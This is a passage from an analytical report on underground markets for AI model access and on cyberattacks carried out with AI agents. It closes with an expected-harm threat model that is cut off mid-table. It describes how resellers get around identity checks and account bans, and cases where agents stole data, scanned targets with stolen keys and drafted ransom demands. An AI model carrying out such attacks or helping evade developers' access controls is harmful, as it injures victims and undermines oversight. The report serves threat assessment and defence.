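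Some intruders want a server only for its computing power. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that criminal and state-backed groups were breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing their own models. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, compares this to mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes a suspected case involving a China-linked espionage group. The victim pays for the computing, but the intruder can use only models it can install.

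### Accounts opened in bulk or shared

Resellers can collect free credit from developers and cloud companies instead of stealing from anyone's account. New customers often get a few dollars' worth, while Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports offers to start-ups of up to $350,000 from Google and up to $100,000 from Anthropic. Resellers open many accounts, pool the credits, and sell access at 70% to 90% below the official price.

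One service that Kirk examined relied on $100 credits for new customers of Amazon's cloud. Its operators made a configuration mistake that revealed nearly 900 active users. If each user consumed a hypothetical $50 worth of model usage a month, the service would need about 450 new credits every month, so opening accounts would be a large part of the operators' work.

Okta saw an AI video company that offered free trials receive more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 internet addresses, or more than 400 per address. Earlier in the year, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had described the same practice, with automated registration, abuse of free trials and constant replacement of accounts.

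Resellers can also share paid accounts. A subscription has a fixed price, but a heavy user can get usage that would cost far more at the developer's API prices. A reseller can buy Anthropic's $200 monthly plan, for example, and divide its allowance among several people. Resellers also sell other customers' unused quota and take advantage of discounts meant for companies or universities.

Resellers offer access as subscriptions, bundles of tokens, or bundles of requests with no limit on tokens per request, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. The request bundles favor customers who send very large requests, so they would suit an agent working through a large body of code.

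### A trade in layers

The largest known market for these pooled accounts serves China. Anthropic doesn't offer its models there, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company that is more than half owned by firms from unsupported places. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes the relays that resell access there, which Chinese developers call transfer stations. Customers pay in yuan through an ordinary payment app and connect their software to the relay instead of to Anthropic.

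Qian divides the trade into layers, and almost nobody works in all of them:

- **Suppliers** register or buy accounts in bulk. Others provide phone numbers and payment cards for the registrations, or study the developer's software to learn when its checks change.
- **Relay operators** take customers' money, spread their requests over the pool and replace accounts as the developer closes them.
- **Customers** include individual programmers, companies, and people who build AI into their own products.
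- **Secondary resellers** buy access wholesale and sell it in small amounts on shopping sites.

Dividing the work this way makes the trade hard to stop. If a developer shuts down one relay, the account suppliers and customers remain, and another operator can take over. Qian's description of how quickly this happens is based on desk research and informal conversations, so it is better evidence of how the trade is organised than of its size.

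Starting a relay also takes little programming. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's July 2026 investigation of the market, which found that most relays run on two free programs. Companies also use these programs legitimately to spread requests over several accounts. The operator's main work is finding cheap access to sell through them. Lenhard's main source was a thread on a Chinese-language forum, so he and Qian both rely heavily on what people in the trade say about themselves.

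### Ordinary customers and shared suppliers

Most relay customers are not criminals in any usual sense. Qian's examples are professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists who want a better model than they can get locally, or the same model for less. Buying from a relay breaks the developer's terms, and running an unregistered one is illegal in China, but both are much less serious than selling a stolen corporate key on a forum. The Chinese authorities rarely punish small relay operators.

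The two markets overlap in their suppliers. Some relays use accounts opened with stolen credit cards, and Willison also mentions chargebacks, in which a customer uses a service and then has the bank reverse the payment. Some relays send requests through unprotected support chatbots, which were among the systems attackers in Pillar's study were looking for. Qian thinks the markets probably share some infrastructure and people, but says the proportion of stolen accounts is hard to verify.

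They also share indirect suppliers. The businesses that register accounts in bulk and provide phone numbers for them also support spam, phishing and loan fraud. A student who pays a relay may therefore unknowingly help keep a criminal supplier in business.

The overlap among customers is much less clear. Nothing obvious would stop a criminal from using an ordinary relay, and Kirk found cheap tokens on sale on underground forums as well as on respectable-looking websites. But neither Kirk nor Qian estimates how many customers use relays for crime. Counting the whole Chinese market as criminal would greatly exaggerate the size of the criminal market.

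Price doesn't show whether resold access is stolen either, so a buyer who avoids the cheapest offers may still get stolen access. The marketplace that Pillar accuses of selling hijacked access charged about half the official price, while relays that split subscriptions or collect free credits often charge much less.

### How resellers responded to identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live photo of their face. Account suppliers with a stock of phone numbers and payment cards now also needed people who could pass these checks.

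According to Qian, relays continued to sell access to Claude, usually at about a tenth of the official price. Some suppliers responded to identity checks by using forged documents and computer-generated faces. Others paid real people, mainly in poorer countries, to complete the checks. The second practice has a precedent in the black market around Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their eyes. Dealers collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

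It isn't clear how often either method works against Anthropic. The company checks only some accounts, so relays could keep operating on accounts it never checks. Continued sales are therefore weak evidence that resellers can pass the checks.

Identity checks should do much more to stop the collection of free credits than the sharing of paid accounts, unless Anthropic also closes the shared accounts quickly. If a verified identity costs $30, nobody will buy one to collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new customers. For a reseller who splits a $200 subscription, the same $30 adds 15% to the first month's cost, and a smaller percentage to the total cost if the account lasts longer.

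Much of the harm falls on the people whose faces and documents the suppliers use. Qian points out that a supplier can resell the same identity to somebody who wants to open a fraudulent bank account, and the identity's real owner may get the blame.

### What a 98% discount hides

Google's researchers have found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for sale on dark-web markets at discounts of up to 97%. At the largest discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Hultquist says some sellers also promise free replacement login details if the model's developer bans the first account.

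Suppose a Chinese relay offers $3,333 of official credit for 425 yuan. On 28 September 2026, IT之家 converted $200 to about 1,346 yuan, a rate of 6.73 yuan to the dollar. The price is therefore about $63, and the discount is:

1 − (63 ÷ 3,333) = 98.1%

The best discount Google reported was 97%, which would make the same credit cost $100. This offer is more than a third cheaper. Qian gives the usual relay price as 1 yuan for each dollar of credit, a discount of about 85% at this exchange rate. At that price the customer would pay 3,333 yuan, nearly eight times the price of this offer.

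Splitting subscriptions could plausibly support the usual price. A reseller who pays $200 for a plan and charges 1 yuan per dollar of use at official prices breaks even once customers have used $1,346 worth. At the rate in the example, customers would have to use more than $10,500 worth. Free credits don't easily explain the offer either. The reseller would need 667 accounts with $5 each to supply $3,333 in credits, and would lose money if each account cost more than about nine cents to open. With $100 credits, the reseller could spend up to $1.89 per account without losing money.

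Stolen keys could explain the price, since they may cost the seller almost nothing. But the customer may also be getting less than $3,333 worth of service. Zhang and colleagues' audit found relays whose answers came from a different model than the advert promised, and a relay can inflate the number of tokens it counts. Both reduce the real discount:

| What the relay delivers for 425 yuan | Value at official prices | Real discount |
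|---|---|---|
| The advertised model, counted honestly | $3,333 | 98% |
| The advertised model, with every token counted twice | $1,667 | 96% |
| A model that costs a tenth as much, counted honestly | $333 | 81% |
| The cheaper model, with every token counted twice | $167 | 62% |

Even the last row looks like a bargain, but only to a customer who would otherwise have paid the official price for the cheaper model. Running an open-weight model on a rented server might cost less still.

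Bans have a similar effect. A customer who has used a tenth of the credit when the relay disappears has paid $63 for $333 of service, the same as if the relay had substituted the cheaper model from the start. Replacing banned accounts also adds a less visible cost. Qian notes that moving a customer to another account loses the discount on cached tokens. A programmer whose agent rereads the same long file at every step could use up the credit much faster than through a single official account.

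The relay may also earn money from what customers send it. Chinese developers describe the trade as "one fish, three meals". The first meal is the markup on access, the second is swapping models and inflating token counts, and the third is selling transcripts of customers' conversations. A transcript of a programmer working through a difficult problem with a frontier model can help train another model by distillation.

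Several developers have said publicly that the markup serves only to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. In the example, a relay that bought its own access at the usual 1 yuan per dollar would lose 2,908 yuan on each sale and would have to recover that loss by selling the logs. It is not known whether anyone pays that much for them. Qian found collections of Claude's answers circulating online with no clear source, but could not verify that relays were systematically selling logs or identify the buyers.

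The danger for most customers is that a stranger will read their source code or use private details to defraud them. Qian also reports warnings of blackmail.

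## AI agents in documented criminal attacks

Investigators have to examine an attack to learn what criminals do with the AI access they buy or steal. The most detailed cases come from AI developers, who can read an attacker's conversations with a model, and from attackers' mistakes, such as leaving a server open to the internet.

### Two cases from Anthropic

Anthropic described two early cases in its August 2025 threat intelligence report. In the first, one criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for ways in, collected passwords and helped choose which files to take. It used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal, who gave the agent its instructions, threatened to publish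 the data and did not encrypt it.

Some of the demands exceeded $500,000, but they don't show how much the criminal earned, because Anthropic can see a customer's requests to Claude but not payments to the customer's Bitcoin wallet. The criminal used Claude through accounts that Anthropic later closed, and sought money mainly from victims rather than other criminals. With an agent, one person did work that a broker, an affiliate and a negotiator might otherwise have shared.

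In the second case, a seller in Britain used Claude to build ransomware and offered it on forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built the working parts without Claude's help. But the buyers received ordinary ransomware with no AI in it, and the seller had no need to mention AI in the advert. A researcher who searches forums for words such as "Claude" could easily miss such a sale.

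### An extortionist who may have had no way to collect

Sysdig reported in June 2026 that an attacker had used stolen access to a model to run an agent. In a case it named JadePuffer, Sysdig concluded that a single hacker had used agents to automate most of a ransomware attack. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, the agents wrote the code for breaking in, stole data and negotiated with the victim. One agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and continued.

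Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that the model may have invented the Bitcoin address in the ransom demand, and that the attacker had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed anyone to recover it. The attacker therefore could not have decrypted a sample file, as LockBit's affiliates do to show victims that paying is worthwhile. Bitsight, another security company, describes JadePuffer as an extortion operation against databases and calls it destructive, which seems accurate.

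Crystal Morin of Sysdig said that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to carry out the same kind of attack. Such a person could plausibly do the same damage but would be much less likely to profit from it. An experienced affiliate would have checked the payment address and tested the decryption, while an unskilled person might not know to do either.

Axios also reports that a lone hacker used AI to attack cloud systems with several well-known techniques. The security company Sygnia estimated that the work took 72 hours and would normally have taken weeks.

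### Stolen cards, stolen logins and ransomware affiliates

From September 2026, investigators described agents that stole much more data. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) reported the security company Gambit's finding that attackers had used open-source agents to break into 27 companies. The attackers also planted software on retail websites to copy customers' card details. That month, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a group of agents working for a financially motivated criminal.

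SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes a server that an attacker had left exposed. The attacker had used two agent programs, Strix and Cairn, to break into three payment processors and steal 737,793 cards and more than 4 million records. Fadilpašić's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (2026) reports that another campaign stole more than 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days, and that its victims paid for most of it.

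Criminals have sold card numbers and logins to each other for decades. Agents used to steal this data can therefore increase the supply even if nobody sells access to an agent. A buyer of stolen cards has no reason to ask how the thief got them. The investigations provide stronger evidence of the thefts than of what happened to the stolen data afterwards.

Ransomware affiliates have also used AI. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware programmes, INC and The Gentlemen. The servers held the AI messages, stolen credentials and 46 versions of the program that encrypts victims' files.

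These affiliates added AI to an existing job. They still used a programme's ransomware, and the division of labour between developer and affiliate remained. This looks like the "vibercrime" scenario, in which criminals adopt AI piecemeal. The thousands of messages also suggest that people were consulting an assistant as they worked, although an agent running alone can produce a long log too.

### A hacking agent for sale

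Bitsight's researchers followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. On one restricted forum, they found a tool for sale that is the nearest thing so far to a packaged agent service. It automates "penetration testing", which normally means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the buyer supplies stolen API keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a spending limit and provides a list of targets. The agent then scans the targets at the key owners' expense.

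The seller supplies the program around the model and leaves the customer to find the model, so this is not a fully managed agent. The seller avoids the main costs of selling an agent, which are paying for computing and replacing accounts. A model developer that cancels a stolen key stops one customer for a while but doesn't directly harm the seller.

The customer takes on those problems instead. Keeping the tool running requires a steady supply of stolen keys, which probably means buying from a second seller. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling keys solely for running scanners like this one. If that happens, the trade will have split much as expected from the economics, with one specialist supplying the agent, another supplying access, and an operator using both.

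Pogorelec writes that the arrangement also sidesteps the developer's safety training. It is doubtful that a stolen key does this, since it gives access to the same safety-trained model as a purchased key. The theft changes who gets the bill and whose account the developer closes. If the tool also gets past the model's guardrails, some other part of the tool must be responsible.

The evidence that the tool works is much weaker than the evidence that someone is selling it. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, about five per machine. The figures come from the seller's dashboard, which would be easy to fake, and Bitsight could not verify them.

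Even if the count is accurate, a "finding" may not give an intruder a way in. Security scanners also report out-of-date software and minor configuration mistakes, many of which are useless to an intruder. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective if even a small share of the findings were accurate. If 2% were, there would be 21 accurate findings, but their value would depend on how serious they were and whether an ordinary scanner would have found them too. None of the evidence shows that a customer has used the tool to break into anything or earned money from it.

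The seller also competes with free software. Attackers can download open-source agents like those in the Gambit case, which limits what anyone can charge for a similar program. Researchers could learn a good deal by buying the tool, as they did with the criminal chatbots of 2023, and running it on their own machines with a key they paid for.

### An agent that looks for its own model

In the summer of 2026, Symantec caught a different kind of agent using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete working instructions. The instructions were to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without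 human approval and had about 74 tools.

People had written the instructions, built the tools and chosen the type of target. The model's owner would have paid for everything after that. In most LLMjacking, the thief uses or resells the model's answers, but here the hijacked model was supposed to run the attack, including finding more victims.

The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out, so the case is good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but not that their plan worked. The instructions set a limit of 100,000 steps, but this does not show that an agent could run that long. Many exposed servers run small open-weight models, which might lose track of the task much earlier. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes the agent as "designed" to operate a full attack without human intervention, but the evidence does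 not show that it has done so.

Markovic's account mentions no sale, and the choice of crime may explain why the attackers would keep such an agent for themselves. Mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer earns little per machine, but it requires no ransom or negotiation, so the agent's owner has little need for affiliates.

Symantec's decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were only checks of what was there or attempts to use stolen keys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) covers a separate set of 14 decoys, which received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses, or fewer than 700, were ever used to ask a model to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests were for lists of models and similar inventory checks.

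### Warnings from three agencies

By November, government agencies were describing a broader increase. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about attacks that use what it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These are programs that turn a model into a hacking agent, often one that attacks many targets at once. Security teams originally built them to test their own defences.

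The UK cyber agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold in the network for later use, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. An intruder could also sell such a foothold.

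This is one of the clearest official statements that resold AI access is contributing to real attacks. It doesn't distinguish between the contributions of resellers and open-weight models. The evidence on which matters more is mixed. Walton told Axios in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models required more expertise and computing power. But Bitsight found that skilled forum members were moving towards open-weight models.

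The two sources of supply, cheap open models and resellers, also overlap. According to Pogorelec, one reseller offered the open-weight model GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, 95% less than the official service's price of $1.12.

The agency did not think the attackers had gained new abilities. According to Martin, it said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents used tools any typical attacker could already get. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

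Much of the concern is about ARTEX, a free program that its developers released in July 2026 for security testing. The FBI has traced malicious use of it back to at least August. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October, but that did little to stop it spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, and that 90% of them first appeared after the removal. The count includes panels that belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

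*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI widened an earlier alert about ARTEX to cover all such tools. The FBI said campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors had been under way since at least October. Its notice calls the technology "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under an executive order, which does not indicate how capable the tools are. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

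The FBI did not say how many incidents had occurred or name any victims. It also did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). In the same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools, which is firmer evidence than a general warning. But CISA did not distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones, as The Hacker News points out.

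Some of the best-documented ARTEX attacks were also not committed for profit. Microsoft linked one to a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose AI agents tried to log in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike linked another to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. That success rate, below 5%, would be poor for a skilled team working by hand, but it matters much less when each attempt takes little effort.

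### Japan's surge in breach reports

Companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day. They reported 303 in the whole of September, or about 10 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, gives monthly totals below 200 from April to June.

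The link to AI is mostly an inference. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, while Xinhua reports the same surge without mentioning AI. The timing fits the NCSC's account, but companies counted the breaches without determining how the intruders had planned them.

The same article gives another partial explanation. Many companies keep data with the same cloud providers, so one successful attack on a provider can produce reports from many companies. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so an intrusion from August can appear in October's figures if it is discovered late. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the 830 reports could come from far fewer attacks.

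There is more direct evidence that criminals or spies have used agents against Japan. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the security company TrendAI's analysis of activity against Japanese targets by a tool with 44 AI agents. This confirms such attacks happen there, but it doesn't show what proportion of the 830 reports they explain.

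### Why the forums looked quieter

Hughes and colleagues found no major disruption of the technical side of cybercrime, but within months three agencies were warning about attacks that used AI agents. The study's evidence and the agencies' evidence barely overlap in time, which is one reason they conflict less than they seem to.

| Source | What it covers | Period | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
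| Hughes and colleagues | Threads on open forums | November 2022 to 10 July 2026 | Members discuss AI, but discussion is not use |
| Bitsight, as reported by Pogorelec | Posts on 16 underground forums | February to August 2026 | Posts mention AI terms |
| NCSC | Attacks on organisations in several sectors | Since September 2026 | The agency identifies agent frameworks |
| FBI, as reported by The Hacker News | Attack campaigns worldwide | Since at least October 2026 | The bureau identifies agent frameworks |
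| Japanese breach reports | Companies outside finance and telecoms | 1 April to 16 October 2026 | Mostly inferred from timing |

The Cambridge data end in the month ARTEX came out, before the earliest misuse the FBI has traced. In June, Rapid7 also found that attackers were not adopting fully autonomous hacking as expected and were mostly using AI to speed up routine work. Both descriptions could have been accurate at the time but out of date by October.

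Bitsight also found the hacking tool on a restricted forum, where the Cambridge study would have missed it. An attacker who downloads a free agent doesn't need a forum seller. Trade in agents could therefore stay small while their use grows quickly.

Counting forum posts can also miss customers. Members of the open forums rarely mentioned WormGPT, yet a 2026 breach of a service with that name exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users, according to Pogorelec, though some may never have paid.

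Incident counts have the opposite problem, because a few people with agents can carry out many attacks. Suppose 50 crews each attack four organisations a month, or 200 in total. If five of the crews get agents and attack 100 organisations each, the total rises to 680. A national agency would see attacks more than triple, even though a researcher reading forum posts would find the other 45 crews working as before.

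The two kinds of evidence largely agree on what agents can do. Forum members used AI to speed up familiar work, and the NCSC saw the same effect in familiar attacks. Sophos found forum users asking each other for basic help with setup while sellers advertised API keys. The attackers in the autumn cases may have been the minority who knew what they were doing.

Bitsight's data suggest that interest in AI had begun to grow before September. Discussion of AI on the 16 forums it tracked rose by 45% between February and August, and mentions of agents and two related technical terms rose by 67%. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over the same period. Bitsight attributes part of that drop to police action and moves to closed channels, so the drop is poor evidence that criminals are giving up ransomware for AI.

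The Cambridge archive for autumn 2026 would help test whether the market spread working agents. If the forums carried many adverts for them, the market would have helped to spread them. If adverts remained rare while attacks increased, free software and private groups probably mattered more than sellers.

### Which attacks get reported

Every case here is public because someone detected it and chose to publish it. An AI developer can see only how its own models are used, and it detects only some of the misuse. Anthropic can investigate a criminal with a Claude account much more easily than one who goes through a relay. Published cases also tend to end with the developer closing the account, which makes its monitoring look good.

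Sysdig, Symantec and Bitsight have a commercial reason to publish alarming cases, just as other security companies have one to publish alarming counts of adverts. An attack carried out mostly by an AI agent will get more attention than one in which an affiliate used a stolen password, so the published cases probably exaggerate the share of attacks that involve AI. They are better evidence that a particular attack happened than of how common such attacks are.

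Careless attackers are also easier to study. SOCRadar could read the ransomware affiliates' AI messages because the affiliates had left seven servers exposed, and the attackers Symantec studied sent their instructions to a decoy. A careful group that ran its own model and tested its targets quietly might appear in none of these reports. Axios quotes researchers who say many early AI-assisted attacks contained basic mistakes, but those are the attacks researchers were most likely to discover.

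Investigators can mistake an ordinary attack for one that used AI, or miss AI that was used. Very rapid activity may come from an agent or from an ordinary script. The FBI says that the word "artex" sometimes appears in traffic or file names, which is a good clue, but attackers can change these labels, and an attack by an agent may then be recorded as an ordinary one.

Several reports may also describe the same activity. The FBI, the NCSC, Microsoft and CrowdStrike all discuss ARTEX, so their warnings are not evidence of four separate increases in crime. Companies that investigate break-ins would provide a better measure if they recorded in every case whether they found signs of an agent and how the attacker paid for the model. They would also have to publish the cases where they found no AI.

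## What resold access changes in misuse threat models

Developers have to decide how to release a model before they know what criminals will do with it. They rely partly on a misuse threat model, an estimate of who might misuse the model and how much damage would follow. It starts with the actor, the actor's skill, and the actor's access to the model. These determine how many attempts to expect and how many will succeed. The last term is the harm from each success. In its simplest form:

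expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) estimated these terms for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided each attack into steps. Human experts, and language models standing in for them, then used a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much it would raise the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the harm. Benchmark scores are a reasonable starting point for estimating the chance of success but a poor guide to the number of attackers, because that depends on who can get access to the model.

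Developers' safety frameworks focus on capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models into tiers, and OpenAI places both of its GPT-6.2 models in the top cybersecurity tier, "Critical". According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a model can qualify if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Such a model would require very little skill from its user. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework aimed to prevent severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set a cyber threshold at a tenfold or greater reduction in the resources needed for high-impact attacks.

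Neither threshold depends on how many people can use the model. Developers limit access separately, through identity checks, monitoring and account bans, and resellers weaken these controls.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Some of the best public evidence on the chance of success comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack without human help.

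One cyber range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve the results.

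A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and estimates how long a task models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. By that point, the measure had too few hard tasks. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

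AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical time and cost.

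| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The widely repeated figures of five hours and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single fastest run. The true success rate could also be below 100%, despite twelve successes in twelve attempts. A model with a 78% chance of solving the range on each attempt would still succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time.

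AISI was most struck by how the two models got into the network. They approached it as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against higher-risk requests. Someone who buys a resold ordinary account therefore gets the same model with safeguards on, and should expect worse results than AISI got. The tests are a better guide to what someone could do with an account approved for security work, which has fewer restrictions.

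### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access once somebody responded. In The Last Ones, a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The NCSC thinks attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

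Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This gives an attacker less to search but removes many of the usual ways in, such as tricking an employee.

A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold, which criminals can buy. At the average asking price Rapid7 reported for late 2024, $2,726, a foothold and a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra would together cost $2,894. The model accounts for 6% of that, and a 90% discount on it would save $151. For an attack like this, a reseller's low price matters much less than its willingness to serve a customer the developer would refuse.

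The tests end when the model has compromised the network, but an extortionist still has to persuade the victim to pay and then launder the money. The tests also leave out legal risk, since a failed run only uses some of AISI's computing. A failed attack can leave evidence for the police, and this is more likely when the attacker is unskilled.

A hardened range is in one respect harder than real crime, because criminals can choose badly protected victims. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

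### How far behind open-weight models are

A buyer who can't get a frontier model can download an open-weight one, so resold access matters only to the extent that the frontier model is more capable. KBY Technologies cites AISI reporting that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. At that lag, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

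If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, the frontier model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open model that lags by four months, and about 2.4 times as long as one that lags by six. This conversion is rough because the newest models have beaten the trend and open models may lag by different amounts in different skills.

How much a few months' difference between models matters depends on the crime. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while a model released a few months later solved it every time. A gap that short can therefore decide whether an attack on a well-protected network works. It matters much less when the target is a company that left its password in public code. A reseller mostly saves that company's attacker the trouble of running a model.

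The lag also limits how long resold access to a given model stays valuable. Once an open-weight model can do a job, developers can no longer prevent that use by closing accounts, and resellers have to offer something newer to justify their prices.

### The assumptions that a reseller breaks

A skilled attacker can get around an AI agent's safeguards once and sell the result to customers who need only enough skill to use it. Threat models usually treat skill and access as properties of the same person. A common version divides attackers into a small skilled group who can get around safeguards and a much larger group who can't. Resale gives some of the larger group access, but sellers can't as easily supply judgement about which victim to threaten or how to move money.

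Developers also tend to count accounts. Banning an attacker's only account removes that attacker, at least until they open another, but banning a relay's account removes no customers and mainly raises the relay's costs. Suppose a relay has 100 accounts and 200 customers, and the developer closes ten accounts a day. If each replacement costs $20, which is within the range that the bulk buyer on Exploit offered for Claude logins, the bans cost the relay $200 a day, or $1 a day per customer. The relay might pass this on by charging each customer an extra $30 a month. Some customers would leave, but the rest could carry on working.

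A relay also mixes its customers' requests. One account in the pool may carry a student's homework, a company's programming and part of a break-in, all under a name that belongs to none of them. The developer may recognise and block a harmful request without knowing who sent it or whether the same person has sent others. This makes it hard to estimate the number of attackers, and banning the account also affects the student and the company.

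A relay that moves a customer between accounts loses the discount on cached tokens, so an operator who wants to save money will keep the task on one account, where the developer can see more of it. Agents that run for hours are therefore probably easier to spot on a relay than people who ask occasional questions.

### Expected harm with and without a reseller

An example with invented figures shows how much these assumptions can matter. In a year without a reseller, 20 skilled attackers use a frontier model, and 400 unskilled ones make do with weaker tools.

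| Group | People | Attempts each | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 20 | 50 | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Unskilled attackers | 400 | 10 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $400,000 |

The total is $5.4 million. Now suppose one of the skilled attackers stops attacking and rents out a working agent. Half of the unskilled attackers subscribe. They make four times as many attempts as before, and each attempt is four times as likely to succeed.

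| Group | People | Attempts each | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 19 | 50 | 10% | $50,000 | $4,750,000 |
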